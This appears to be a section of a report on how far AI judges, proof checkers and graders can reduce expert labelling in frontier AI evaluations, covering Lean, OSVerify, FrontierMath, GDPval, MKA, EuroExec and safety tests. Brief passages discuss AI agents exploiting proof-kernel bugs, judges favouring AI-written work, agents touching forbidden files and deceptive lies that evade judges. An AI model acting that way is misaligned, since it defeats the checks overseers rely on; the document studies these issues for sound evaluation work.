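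Xu and colleagues' results show how an evaluated model can gain from a judge's advantage. They had models produce several answers to each mathematics, programming and instruction-following task and used TIR-Judge to pick one. Its picks were more accurate than those of a text-only judge, by 3.9 to 6.7 points on the harder benchmarks. Picking answers this way raises the score b, but TIR-Judge preferred the remaining wrong answers to the alternatives, so it is poorly suited to grading them.

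An evaluation can be valid even if the judge has tools that the model lacks. A developer who wants to know how well a model answers from memory can give web search only to the judge, and any resulting gain in the judge's accuracy is real. But if people will use the model with search, the model should also have search during the evaluation, and the judge will then have to find mistakes that the model's own searches missed.

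More time may also help the judge. It could spend an hour testing a patch that the model tested for a minute, and the longer testing can expose rare failures. However, the developer could give the model that hour too, and has less reason not to as computing gets cheaper. Giving the model the hidden tests would spoil the evaluation, so these tests give the judge an advantage as long as they stay hidden and the model has not learned to predict them.

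## Proof checkers

A mathematical proof can rule out the faults that tests miss, but someone has to check it, and in research mathematics only a few specialists may be able to. If the proof is written in a formal language, a simple program can check it instead. That program can't find proofs, which makes this the clearest case of a weak checker grading a strong solver.

### How Lean checks a proof

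Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The second line proves it by applying a fact from Lean's library, `Nat.add_comm`, to a and b. Lean works out what the second line proves and checks that it matches the statement in the first. If the second line ended in `b a` instead of `a b`, it would prove that b + a equals a + b. A person would call that the same fact, but Lean would reject the proof because it doesn't match the statement.

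Longer proofs combine many such steps. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a proof counts only once the kernel, a small part of Lean, has checked it. This check doesn't depend on understanding why the proof works, so a proof that uses an unfamiliar idea is no harder to check, whereas AI judges often reject correct solutions that they can't follow. Checking is also fast. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one new checker can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

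The kernel itself can have bugs, and a bug that let a false theorem through would lower q. AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, and Lean's developers responded by releasing four more kernels, so that a false proof would have to pass all of them. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its checking rules can't lead to a contradiction. Breitner, con-leche's creator, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being told to.

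### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), describes VP ≠ VNP as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers had seen as a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an n×n matrix grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) of them for some constant c, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3.

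In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard. The proof came with a Lean version, but Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that the paper "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Lean could already check the proof, even though a referee would have been unable to follow the argument.

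The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude, is too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not.

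The withdrawals are only weak evidence that formal checking works. All three came from a single error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error would probably have fallen in that group by chance. A better reason to trust formal checking is that Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

### What people still have to judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches the paper's claim. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers a mistake in that judgment a more serious concern than bugs in Lean.

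Xena gives an example of a short formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but nobody can prove it. This kind of mistake can make a model fail a task unfairly, but it can't produce a false success.

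A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If a statement assumes that some whole number is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from it. A proof can also rest on an added axiom, or on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a single `sorry` can let Lean accept everything that depends on it. A program can search for added axioms and placeholders, and noze reports none in the main files of ten results that OpenAI released in August.

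Mistakes in definitions are harder to find. Mathlib still lacks some of the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so one formal statement of it relies on more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The Xena post reports that, in mid-November, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

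According to Xena, the proof itself is the best evidence that this statement is right. This is plausible because a wrong definition would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false. But the argument fails when a mistaken definition weakens the claim, because a weaker claim is easier to prove.

The October release also provides the closest thing to a measured error rate. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, and a Lean expert can usually spot such a gap by reading the formal statement.

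The 13% therefore measures missing coverage rather than subtle mistranslation. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the informal ones, so the rate of mistranslation in the release is unknown. Xena expects few problems. If experts compared 100 randomly chosen statements and found no mismatch, the rate would probably be below 3%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports disagreement over whether the formal statement matches the informal claim in an earlier case, OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

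Some systems now automate part of this comparison. *Turing Agent* (2026) uses separate agents to translate a claim into Lean and to search for its proof. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that compares meanings, tests formulas numerically and looks for statements that are true only because their assumptions can never hold. An agent corrects simple mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a missing assumption, and refers the rest to people.

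Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish whether the result is new or properly credited. OpenAI's ten August results all had Lean versions, but researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes OpenAI as taking responsibility for the results' correctness and promising small updates to the paper. Liu gives a simpler example. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős, with Lean versions of the proofs, but one of the problems solved that month had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese team-selection test. If an evaluation counts solutions to open problems, an expert still has to search the literature.

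### Proofs without a formal version

More than half of the October manuscripts had no Lean code, so people or AI judges have to read them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a judge built for this purpose. OSVerify relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find, as does Leike's proposal for checking large programs.

OSVerify splits a proof in two, then splits the halves again. A model called the proposer lists possible errors in the whole proof and in each piece. A second model, the validator, sees the problem, the full proof and one proposed error, and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The validator repeats this 16 times for each proposed error, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one error passes a threshold. The developer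 can set the threshold to limit how many correct proofs OSVerify rejects.

Results with the open model gpt-oss-120b support the idea behind the design. When it judged whole proofs of research-level problems, it gave an incorrect proof a higher rejection score than a correct one about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. When it judged single proposed errors, it ranked a serious one above a harmless or imaginary one about 90% of the time. The second figure assumes the proposer has already found the error.

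Nie and colleagues deliberately used weaker models as judges and gave them no reference solutions or proof checkers. The next table shows the share of incorrect proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could reject at most 5% of correct ones. "Voting" means judging the whole proof 16 times and counting the rejections. The τ in brackets is the value if p is 95% and the evaluated model scores 50%.

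| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% (1.2) | 70% (1.8) | 90% (3.5) |
| Hard2Verify | 69% (1.8) | 85% (2.8) | 83% (2.6) |
| First Proof, research level | 36% (1.2) | 58% (1.5) | 62% (1.6) |

The Putnam result is the least informative about label savings. The correct proofs in that set were official solutions written by people, while the incorrect ones came from AI models, so the test doesn't show how often OSVerify would reject a model's own correct proofs. The First Proof set is closer to a frontier evaluation, since it uses problems from mathematicians' current research and people labeled the solutions as correct or incorrect. The saving on that set stays below a factor of two. It has only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allows one wrong rejection, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same proofs they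 used to report the results.

OSVerify is more useful for finding correct proofs than for estimating how many there are. If one in 20 candidate proofs is correct, experts who review everything read 20 proofs for each correct one. If the trained validator screened the proofs first, with the error rates it had on First Proof, experts would read about 8.5 for each correct one. Using the same verdicts to estimate the share of correct proofs would save less than 7% of the labels needed.

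A second AI referee, described in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), accepted 8 of 11 valid research-level proofs and rejected all 10 invalid ones. On that sample τ is 2.3. But because there were only 10 invalid proofs, the true q could be as low as 74%, which would reduce τ to about 1.3. The underlying models often flagged a field's unstated conventions as errors, so a better judge may need specialist knowledge as well as careful logic.

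Stronger models make OSVerify more useful to working mathematicians. Using GPT-6 Astra, it found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and human experts confirmed them. Running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after 12 rounds of review by newer models had found nothing. Liu, who recounts both cases, helped develop OSVerify. Both are also selected successes, so they don't show how often it raises false alarms.

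The 11 preprints also show that a judge's accuracy depends on what the label means. All 11 contained mistakes, but their main conclusions held after correction. A judge that rejected them all would be right every time if the label records whether a paper is free of mistakes, but wrong every time if it records whether the main result is true.

### How formal proofs change the experts' work

The saving is largest when experts write the formal statements before the evaluation. Lean's public leaderboard for formalization works this way. Reviewers carefully check each new problem, and a program then grades every submitted solution. A checked statement can be reused for every model, like an answer key, and experts don't have to label the proofs. The score measures how often a model can produce a formal proof, which is a narrower skill than finding a convincing argument in words.

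If the model writes its own formal statements, experts have to check that they match the task. Suppose Lean accepts proofs for 80% of a model's answers, but 5% of those prove something other than what the task asked, and half of the remaining answers are correct. The true score is then 86%. If a full review of an answer takes ten hours and checking a statement takes one, fully reviewing 300 random answers takes 3,000 hours. Checking the statements of 213 accepted answers and fully reviewing 39 of the others estimates the score with the same precision in about 600 hours.

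The saving comes from giving the two groups different kinds of review. If the developer instead used Lean's acceptance as an ordinary verdict and fully reviewed a random sample, τ would be only 1.4.

The saving also depends on how many correct proofs have a formal version. If only 45% do, Lean accepts no incorrect proofs and the model scores 90%, then τ is 1.08 when experts label a random sample of proofs and 1.8 when they review only those Lean has not accepted. If 90% of correct proofs have a formal version, the second method gives a tenfold saving.

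That share may rise quickly. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model formalize their own results. But *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that formalizing everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage if people do it badly. In an evaluation, badly written definitions would create more work for the experts who check what the theorems state.

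## Which frontier evaluations fit

Whether an AI judge can save more than half of the expert labels depends on four facts about an evaluation: what counts as ground truth, what the judge has to check, whether its error rate is known and lower than current models' error rate, and whether expert labels are scarce. The table compares evaluations in use in late 2026 on these four facts. FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems, ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar computer games, and BrowseComp tests whether they can find obscure facts on the web. MKA and GDPval test professional work such as reports and spreadsheets, and EuroExec tests business decisions.

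| Evaluation | Ground truth | What the judge checks | Fewer errors than the model? | Expert needed for each answer? | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–4 | Answer key | Nothing, software compares answers | Yes, if the keys are right | No | Not needed |
| FrontierMath, open problems | Properties a solution must have | Nothing, a program tests them | Yes, for accepted solutions | Only for accepted solutions | Not needed |
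| ARC-AGI-3 | State of the game | Nothing | Yes | No | Not needed |
| BrowseComp | Answer key | Whether two short answers match | Probably | No | Not needed |
| Forecasting | The outcome | Nothing, once the outcome is known | Not before the outcome | No | Not needed |
| MKA | Experts' marks on detailed criteria | Each criterion | Yes, 3.8% against about 27% | For audits | About 6 per criterion |
| GDPval | Experts' preferences | Which of two pieces of work is better | Yes, 34% against about 50% | Yes | 1.1 to 1.3 |
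| EuroExec | Experts' marks | A checklist and general quality | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Safety tests, 1% failures | Experts' rulings | Whether an output is unsafe | Often unknown | Yes | 1.85 in the example below |

### Mathematics graded by programs

The main FrontierMath set has 338 problems, and the 43 hardest form Tier 4. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and software marks the answer right or wrong, so nobody has to read it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model scored 98% on Tier 4, or about one failure.

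The experts' work goes into the problems and their keys, which contained many mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. If a third of the keys had been wrong, then under the assumptions used earlier for wrong keys, software that compares answers perfectly would have had a τ of 2.0 for a model with a true score of 50% and 1.2 for one with a true score of 90%.

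GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that the corrected answer keys are mostly right, because a wrong key normally causes a correct answer to be marked wrong. The inference would be stronger if the benchmark were independent of OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

A separate set contains unsolved problems, for which nobody can write an answer key. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid with 668 rows and columns, filled with 1 and −1, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. There are too many possible grids to try them all, but a program can confirm a solution by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic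 researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

Verifiers are better at rejecting wrong solutions than at recognizing every correct one. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not have detected correct solutions reliably enough. A verifier can usually confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, can't be solved in the required form, so a model's failure on one of them is weak evidence about the model's ability.

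Mathematicians confirm each solution that a verifier accepts, which takes little time because solutions are rare. Deciding who solved a problem can be harder. When a team of people and AI settled a question about a symmetry group called M23, one member said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first credited the result to humans, and in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases.

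The need for a verifier also restricts what the benchmark can measure. The problems mostly ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially good at such problems. Progress on them could overstate AI's progress in mathematics as a whole.

Formal proofs allow a wider choice of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) asks models to use Lean to prove or disprove 68 conjectures of Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI. Running one model on the whole set can cost $20,400, while checking its proofs costs almost nothing, so a cheaper judge would not noticeably reduce the cost of this evaluation.

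### Games, web searches and forecasts

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and the goal of a game without instructions. The game records whether the agent completed a level and how many actions it took, so the score needs no judge. When the benchmark launched, every frontier model scored below 1%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard test software, as Buntz (2026) reports in the magazine Research & Development World. With an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls, it scored 99.9%.

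The two scores differ by 37 points even though the game graded both runs correctly. People may disagree about which setup measures the model more fairly, but more labels would not settle that.

Grading BrowseComp takes a little more judgement. The benchmark has 1,266 questions that are hard to answer but have short, easily checked answers, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). The judge compares the model's answer with the question writer's. *BrowseMaster* (2025) used xVerify-9B, a judge with 9 billion parameters, for this. A smaller judge would probably be enough, since a model with 1.7 billion parameters matched short mathematical answers almost perfectly in the answer-matching study.

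Labels are not the scarce resource here either. *BrowseMaster* used only 200 of the questions because access to a search service was limited. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* introduced a 120-question version because running agents on the full set takes too much computing for many university groups. It kept 60 of those questions for validation. With 60 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is 6.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the full set. Using fewer questions saved searches and computing but reduced precision, and a better judge could not have prevented that loss.

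The keys may also be incomplete, because a question's author knows one answer that meets all the conditions but can't easily know that no other answer does. If a model finds a second valid answer, the judge will reject it. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart, required questions that were hard to answer by direct search but easy to verify, each with a single answer that stays true over time.

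A judge could often confirm an answer by searching, without the answer key. This would be valuable for new questions from users, where no key exists and a researcher might need an hour to check an answer. BrowseComp scores don't measure this ability because the usual judges have the key.

Forecasts can be labeled without a grader once the outcome is known. Suppose a model predicts whether a central bank will raise its interest rate by the end of March. Anyone can look up the answer in April, but a judge grading the prediction in February has to make its own forecast. On yes-or-no questions, the judge's grades are therefore correct exactly as often as its forecasts. If the judge is right 75% of the time and the model 80%, the factor-of-two limit on label savings applies in full.

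A developer who doesn't want to wait can ask the model about events that happened too recently for it to have learned about them. The outcome is then privileged information, provided the model can't find it by searching. A judge with the outcome can check answers almost perfectly, but so can a program or a layperson. Experts are needed mainly for vaguely worded questions, such as whether a ceasefire "held".

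The number of independent outcomes limits forecasting tests much more than grading does. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of 100 events it rates as 70% likely that actually happen has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The error is larger if many of the events depend on the same election. A judge can't reduce this uncertainty after the outcomes are known.

### Professional work

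Expert labels are expensive in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, evaluating a model takes roughly 2,000 expert hours.

OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The difference is small, but both figures are low. If a model wins half of its comparisons and there are no ties, 66% agreement gives a τ of only 1.1. If the label is instead the experts' consensus rather than one expert's opinion, and errors are independent, the grader would match it about 74% of the time, which gives a τ of 1.3.

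The grader's advantage is also smallest on capable models, where developers need it most. It agreed with experts less on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably, and they don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, nevertheless uses a panel of AI judges to rank newer models on these 220 tasks by Elo rating, as in chess. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version placed human experts' work at about 1,000 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now fixes the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. If the scale is otherwise unchanged, the judges would prefer that model's work to the experts' about 97% of the time. It would take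 expert labels to find out whether the model is that good or AI judges favour work by AI.

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, achieved much higher agreement by giving the judge an easier question. Their Google DeepMind benchmark has 200 private tasks from 83 occupations, and ten separate tasks are public as examples. In one example, the agent traces staff movements between 15 departments in two charts and produces a workbook that ranks where each department's staff came from. An expert spent three to eight hours solving each private task and writing an average of 71 criteria for it. Each criterion states the expected value or property, so the judge, GPT-6 Luna, can mark a workbook like the one in the example without seeing the charts. It looks at the pages and runs code to inspect formulas.

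Three experts independently marked one piece of work for each of 50 tasks and agreed unanimously on 99.7% of the criteria. The judge wrongly passed 7.1% of the criteria that most of the experts failed and wrongly failed 2.1% of those that most of them passed, for an overall error rate of 3.8%. That is about a seventh of the error rate of Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model, which missed about 27% of the criteria by weight. The judge's τ on single criteria is 6.1.

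The judge's total scores correlated with the experts' at 0.966, which gives a τ of about 15. With only 50 pieces of work, the true τ could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 26. The benefit is also smaller because the benchmark has only 200 pieces. Under Arawjo's formula, 50 expert-marked pieces and the judge's marks on the other 150 are as informative as about 167 expert-marked pieces, a 3.3-fold gain.

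These are the best measured results for a judge of long professional work, but the experts marked only the more heavily weighted criteria. GPT-6 Luna was also not among the four models tested, so how much weaker it is at doing the work is unknown. Singh and colleagues see no sign that Luna favours its own family, because GPT-6 Astra came last, but this is weak evidence because Luna could have favoured Astra and still ranked it last. A better test would use the experts' marks to compare Luna's errors across the four models.

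The same judge marked GDPval tasks against expert-written criteria, and Gemini 4 Carbon met 88.1% of them by weight. If Luna's error rates were the same there, τ would be 4.3 on single criteria, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for predicting experts' preferences on the same benchmark. The saving is higher because the ground truth is different, and the criteria may omit things that experts care about.

The two GDPval studies offer weak evidence that experts notice flaws the written criteria don't capture. In Patwardhan and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A prompt that told it to check its work carefully, partly by viewing its files as images, raised its win rate by five points. When Singh and colleagues took away Gemini 4 Carbon's ability to view images, its score on the written criteria did not change. They conclude that GDPval tasks don't require vision,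 but the criteria may just not capture the poor formatting that experts notice. The newer model may also format its work well without looking, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

Judges do worse when people disagree about the criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators independently wrote marking criteria for the same business cases. Their lists averaged about 11 items and typically differed in length by three or four. Human and automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, which gives a τ of roughly 1.4. Reviewers still called 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable. Acceptance rates are a poor substitute for a correlation because a reviewer can accept a grade while preferring a rather different one.

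A judge's average error is just as misleading. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares AI graders with teaching assistants on student projects marked out of 100. The last column is calculated from the correlation.

| Grader | Average error in points | Correlation with assistants | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | 0.74 | 2.2 |
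| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9 | 0.69 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.1 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 | 0.46 | 1.3 |

Claude Opus 5.5 marked far too harshly but fairly consistently. Debiasing removes a consistent error, so this model would save more labels than the two graders whose marks were closest to the assistants'. The graders did not see the results of running the students' code, and judges that see them might do better.

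### An AI judge tested against executives

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tests advice on difficult business situations in Europe, such as a decision that involves a German works council. Forty-seven professionals wrote its 413 tasks, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. Two experts marked every answer against the checklist and on five general qualities, such as reasoning. Reading six models' answers to one task took an expert about five hours, and the whole study took more than 4,000 hours. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks, while human experts solved 92.4% of a subset of 33.

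DeepSeek v4-Pro then marked the same answers. On the general qualities, scored from 1 to 5, it gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54, compared with the experts' 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72, compared with their 3.04. On the checklist, it was too strict with all six models, by 1 to 11 percentage points. But it ranked the six models in the same order as the experts on both measures.

Within single questions, the judge's ranking of the six answers agreed with an individual expert's ranking more closely than two experts' rankings agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues regard this as an artefact of the judge exaggerating the differences between models, but exaggeration alone can't raise a rank correlation, which depends only on order. More likely, the judge follows each model's general quality, while individual experts vary more from answer to answer.

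A judge can save labels in estimating one model's score only if it can tell that model's good answers from its bad ones. Recognizing that Fable 5 usually beats Mistral Large doesn't help. The study doesn't report correlations within a single model's answers, so the judge's τ is unknown.

The experts' disagreement still puts a rough ceiling on τ. Two experts' marks for the same answer correlated at 0.52 on the checklist and 0.29 on the general qualities. If each mark is a shared judgement plus independent error, a judge that reproduced the shared judgement exactly would have a τ of 2.1 against one expert's checklist marks and 1.4 against one expert's quality scores. Against the average of two experts' marks, these ceilings rise to 3.2 and 1.8. They may be too high for answers from a single model, because the correlations include differences between models.

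EuroExec also shows that developers can sometimes save expert labels without using an AI judge. Arnal and colleagues found that 100 questions would typically have been enough to rank the six models at the 1% significance level, so a developer who wanted only the ranking could have used a quarter of the labels.

### Rare failures in safety tests

Safety tests measure how often a model can be provoked into harmful or deceptive behaviour. Dorner and colleagues say their theorem covers these tests, with "safe" in place of "correct". The score b is then the share of safe outputs, which is close to 100% for a well-behaved model.

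Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and a judge accepts 99% of the safe outputs and catches 95% of the unsafe ones. Its accuracy is 98.96%, slightly below the 99% accuracy of a judge that calls everything safe. It flags 95 unsafe outputs and 99 safe ones, so about half of its alarms are false. With a random labelled sample, τ is 1.85.

The same judge does much worse when failures are rarer. If one output in 10,000 is unsafe, only about one alarm in 106 is real, and τ is 1.01. Saving labels through debiasing is therefore especially hard on tests for very rare failures, even with a judge that would be excellent on an ordinary benchmark.

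Experts can get a more precise estimate by choosing which outputs to label rather than picking them all at random. Because the judge flags only about 2% of the outputs, experts can label every flagged output and use their remaining time on a random sample of the rest. For each way of using 1,200 labels, the next table shows how many labels on randomly chosen outputs would give the same precision.

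| Use of 1,200 expert labels | If the judge catches 95% | If the judge catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no judge | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Random sample, corrected with verdicts | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Every flagged output and a random sample of the rest | 6,900 | 2,300 |

Selective labelling gave mixed results when Liu, Zou and colleagues tested it on human ratings, but those ratings were not about rare events. It should help more here, because nearly all the uncertainty is in a small set that experts can read in full.

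The weak point is the large pile of unflagged outputs. If the judge catches 95% of unsafe outputs, that pile contains only five, and a random sample of about 1,000 has a 58% chance of including none of them. In that case, the experts could say only that the failure rate is between 0.95% and about 1.25%. That range is still useful, and finding it doesn't require knowing q beforehand. Without the sample, a developer would have to assume that the judge had missed nothing.

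Whether the judge has an advantage depends on the kind of failure. If an agent in a test environment copies a file it was told not to touch, the system's log records it, and checking the log takes no expertise. If a model gives instructions for making a dangerous substance, only a specialist may know whether they would work, and a weaker judge may know less than the model. The judge can see that the model didn't refuse, but may not be able to tell a harmless wrong recipe from a dangerous correct one.

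Deception is harder to label, because a false statement is deceptive only if the model had reason to know it was false. Testers can create a clear case by giving the model a fact and an incentive to hide it, then asking about it. A judge that knows the planted fact only has to compare it with the reply. As with planted errors, the q measured in such tests may be higher than the q for deception that arises on its own. The most successful lies would also be the most likely to get past both the judge and the experts.

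### Easy checks and scarce experts

The evaluations with nearly perfect checks need few expert labels, so the factor-of-two limit on label savings never restricted them. Programs grade FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, small models can compare BrowseComp answers with an answer key, and anyone can look up the outcome of a forecast. GDPval and EuroExec use thousands of expert hours, but the judge's advantage on GDPval is small, and nobody has measured it on EuroExec.

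The features that let a weak model check an answer, such as a stated value or a short certificate, usually let a program or a layperson check it too. An evaluation needs an expert to grade each answer mainly when nobody could write down in advance what makes an answer right, which also leaves a weak judge little to rely on.

A weaker judge is useful where checking takes careful reading but little expertise. For example, a weaker model with the right criterion can tell whether a slide deck explains why one department lost staff, which a program can't do reliably. Open answers with keys, detailed rubrics and proofs with formal statements all fit this description to some degree. Such cases are probably numerous, because much professional work contains facts and calculations that have a right answer. MKA's experts wrote 14,284 criteria across ten sectors, including law, medicine and engineering,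 and the experts who applied them rarely disagreed. Developers can also reuse keys and criteria for every new model, and AI can draft them for experts to confirm.

MKA's tasks, for example, took between 600 and 1,600 expert hours to write. If an expert took two hours to mark one piece of work, auditing 50 pieces instead of marking 167 would save 234 hours per model. After seven models, the total saved would exceed even the 1,600-hour figure.

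That is a real saving, but perhaps not of *expert* labels. Once a criterion states the expected value, a trained non-expert could probably do most of the marking for less money. The judge would then replace fairly cheap work, while the expensive work of writing the criteria would remain. The saving also depends on accepting the criteria as the definition of good work, and the earlier tests with inserted medical errors showed how much a list of criteria can miss.

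Well-known benchmarks are also a biased sample of the tasks people care about. Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that benchmarks without clear, quickly checked answers would struggle to become popular. Checkable evaluations are therefore common partly because researchers find checkable tasks convenient to measure. No comparable set of evaluations exists for judging whether a research plan is promising, and experts may disagree about that for years.

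The advantage also shrinks as models meet more of the criteria. MKA separates criteria that older models already met reliably from harder ones. The four newest models meet more than 95% of the first group, where a judge with Luna's error rates would have a τ of about 2.5. On the harder group, where the best model scores 57%, τ would be 6.0.

Many long tasks combine checkable and uncheckable parts. For example, a report on a possible factory site contains costs and distances that a judge can check against an answer key, and a recommendation that only an expert can assess. Artificial Analysis divides its AA-Briefcase benchmark in a similar way, using pass-or-fail checks for instructions, evidence and conclusions, and separate comparisons for analytical quality and presentation.

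Even a judge that marks the checkable part perfectly saves only a limited number of labels when estimating the total mark. Suppose the two parts contribute equally to the variation in total marks and are uncorrelated. The judge's marks explain half of that variation, so τ is 2. A tenfold saving would require them to explain 90%. If the two parts correlate at 0.5, because models that get the facts right also tend to reason well, τ rises to 4. In EuroExec, checklist results and quality scores correlated at 0.69, but the same expert gave both marks, which probably inflates the correlation.

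Dividing the work also shortens each review. Suppose an expert would need two hours for each of 300 reports and would spend half of that time on facts. If the judge marks the facts perfectly and the scores for facts and recommendations are unrelated, the expert can get the same precision by reviewing only the recommendations in 150 reports, which takes 150 hours instead of 600.

The two parts are rarely this separate. A recommendation based on a wrong cost estimate may be worthless even if it is well argued. In MKA, 29.5% of the criteria list other criteria as prerequisites, although the scoring ignores these links. Experts who assess only the recommendation would need to see which facts the judge had marked as wrong and check some of those marks themselves.
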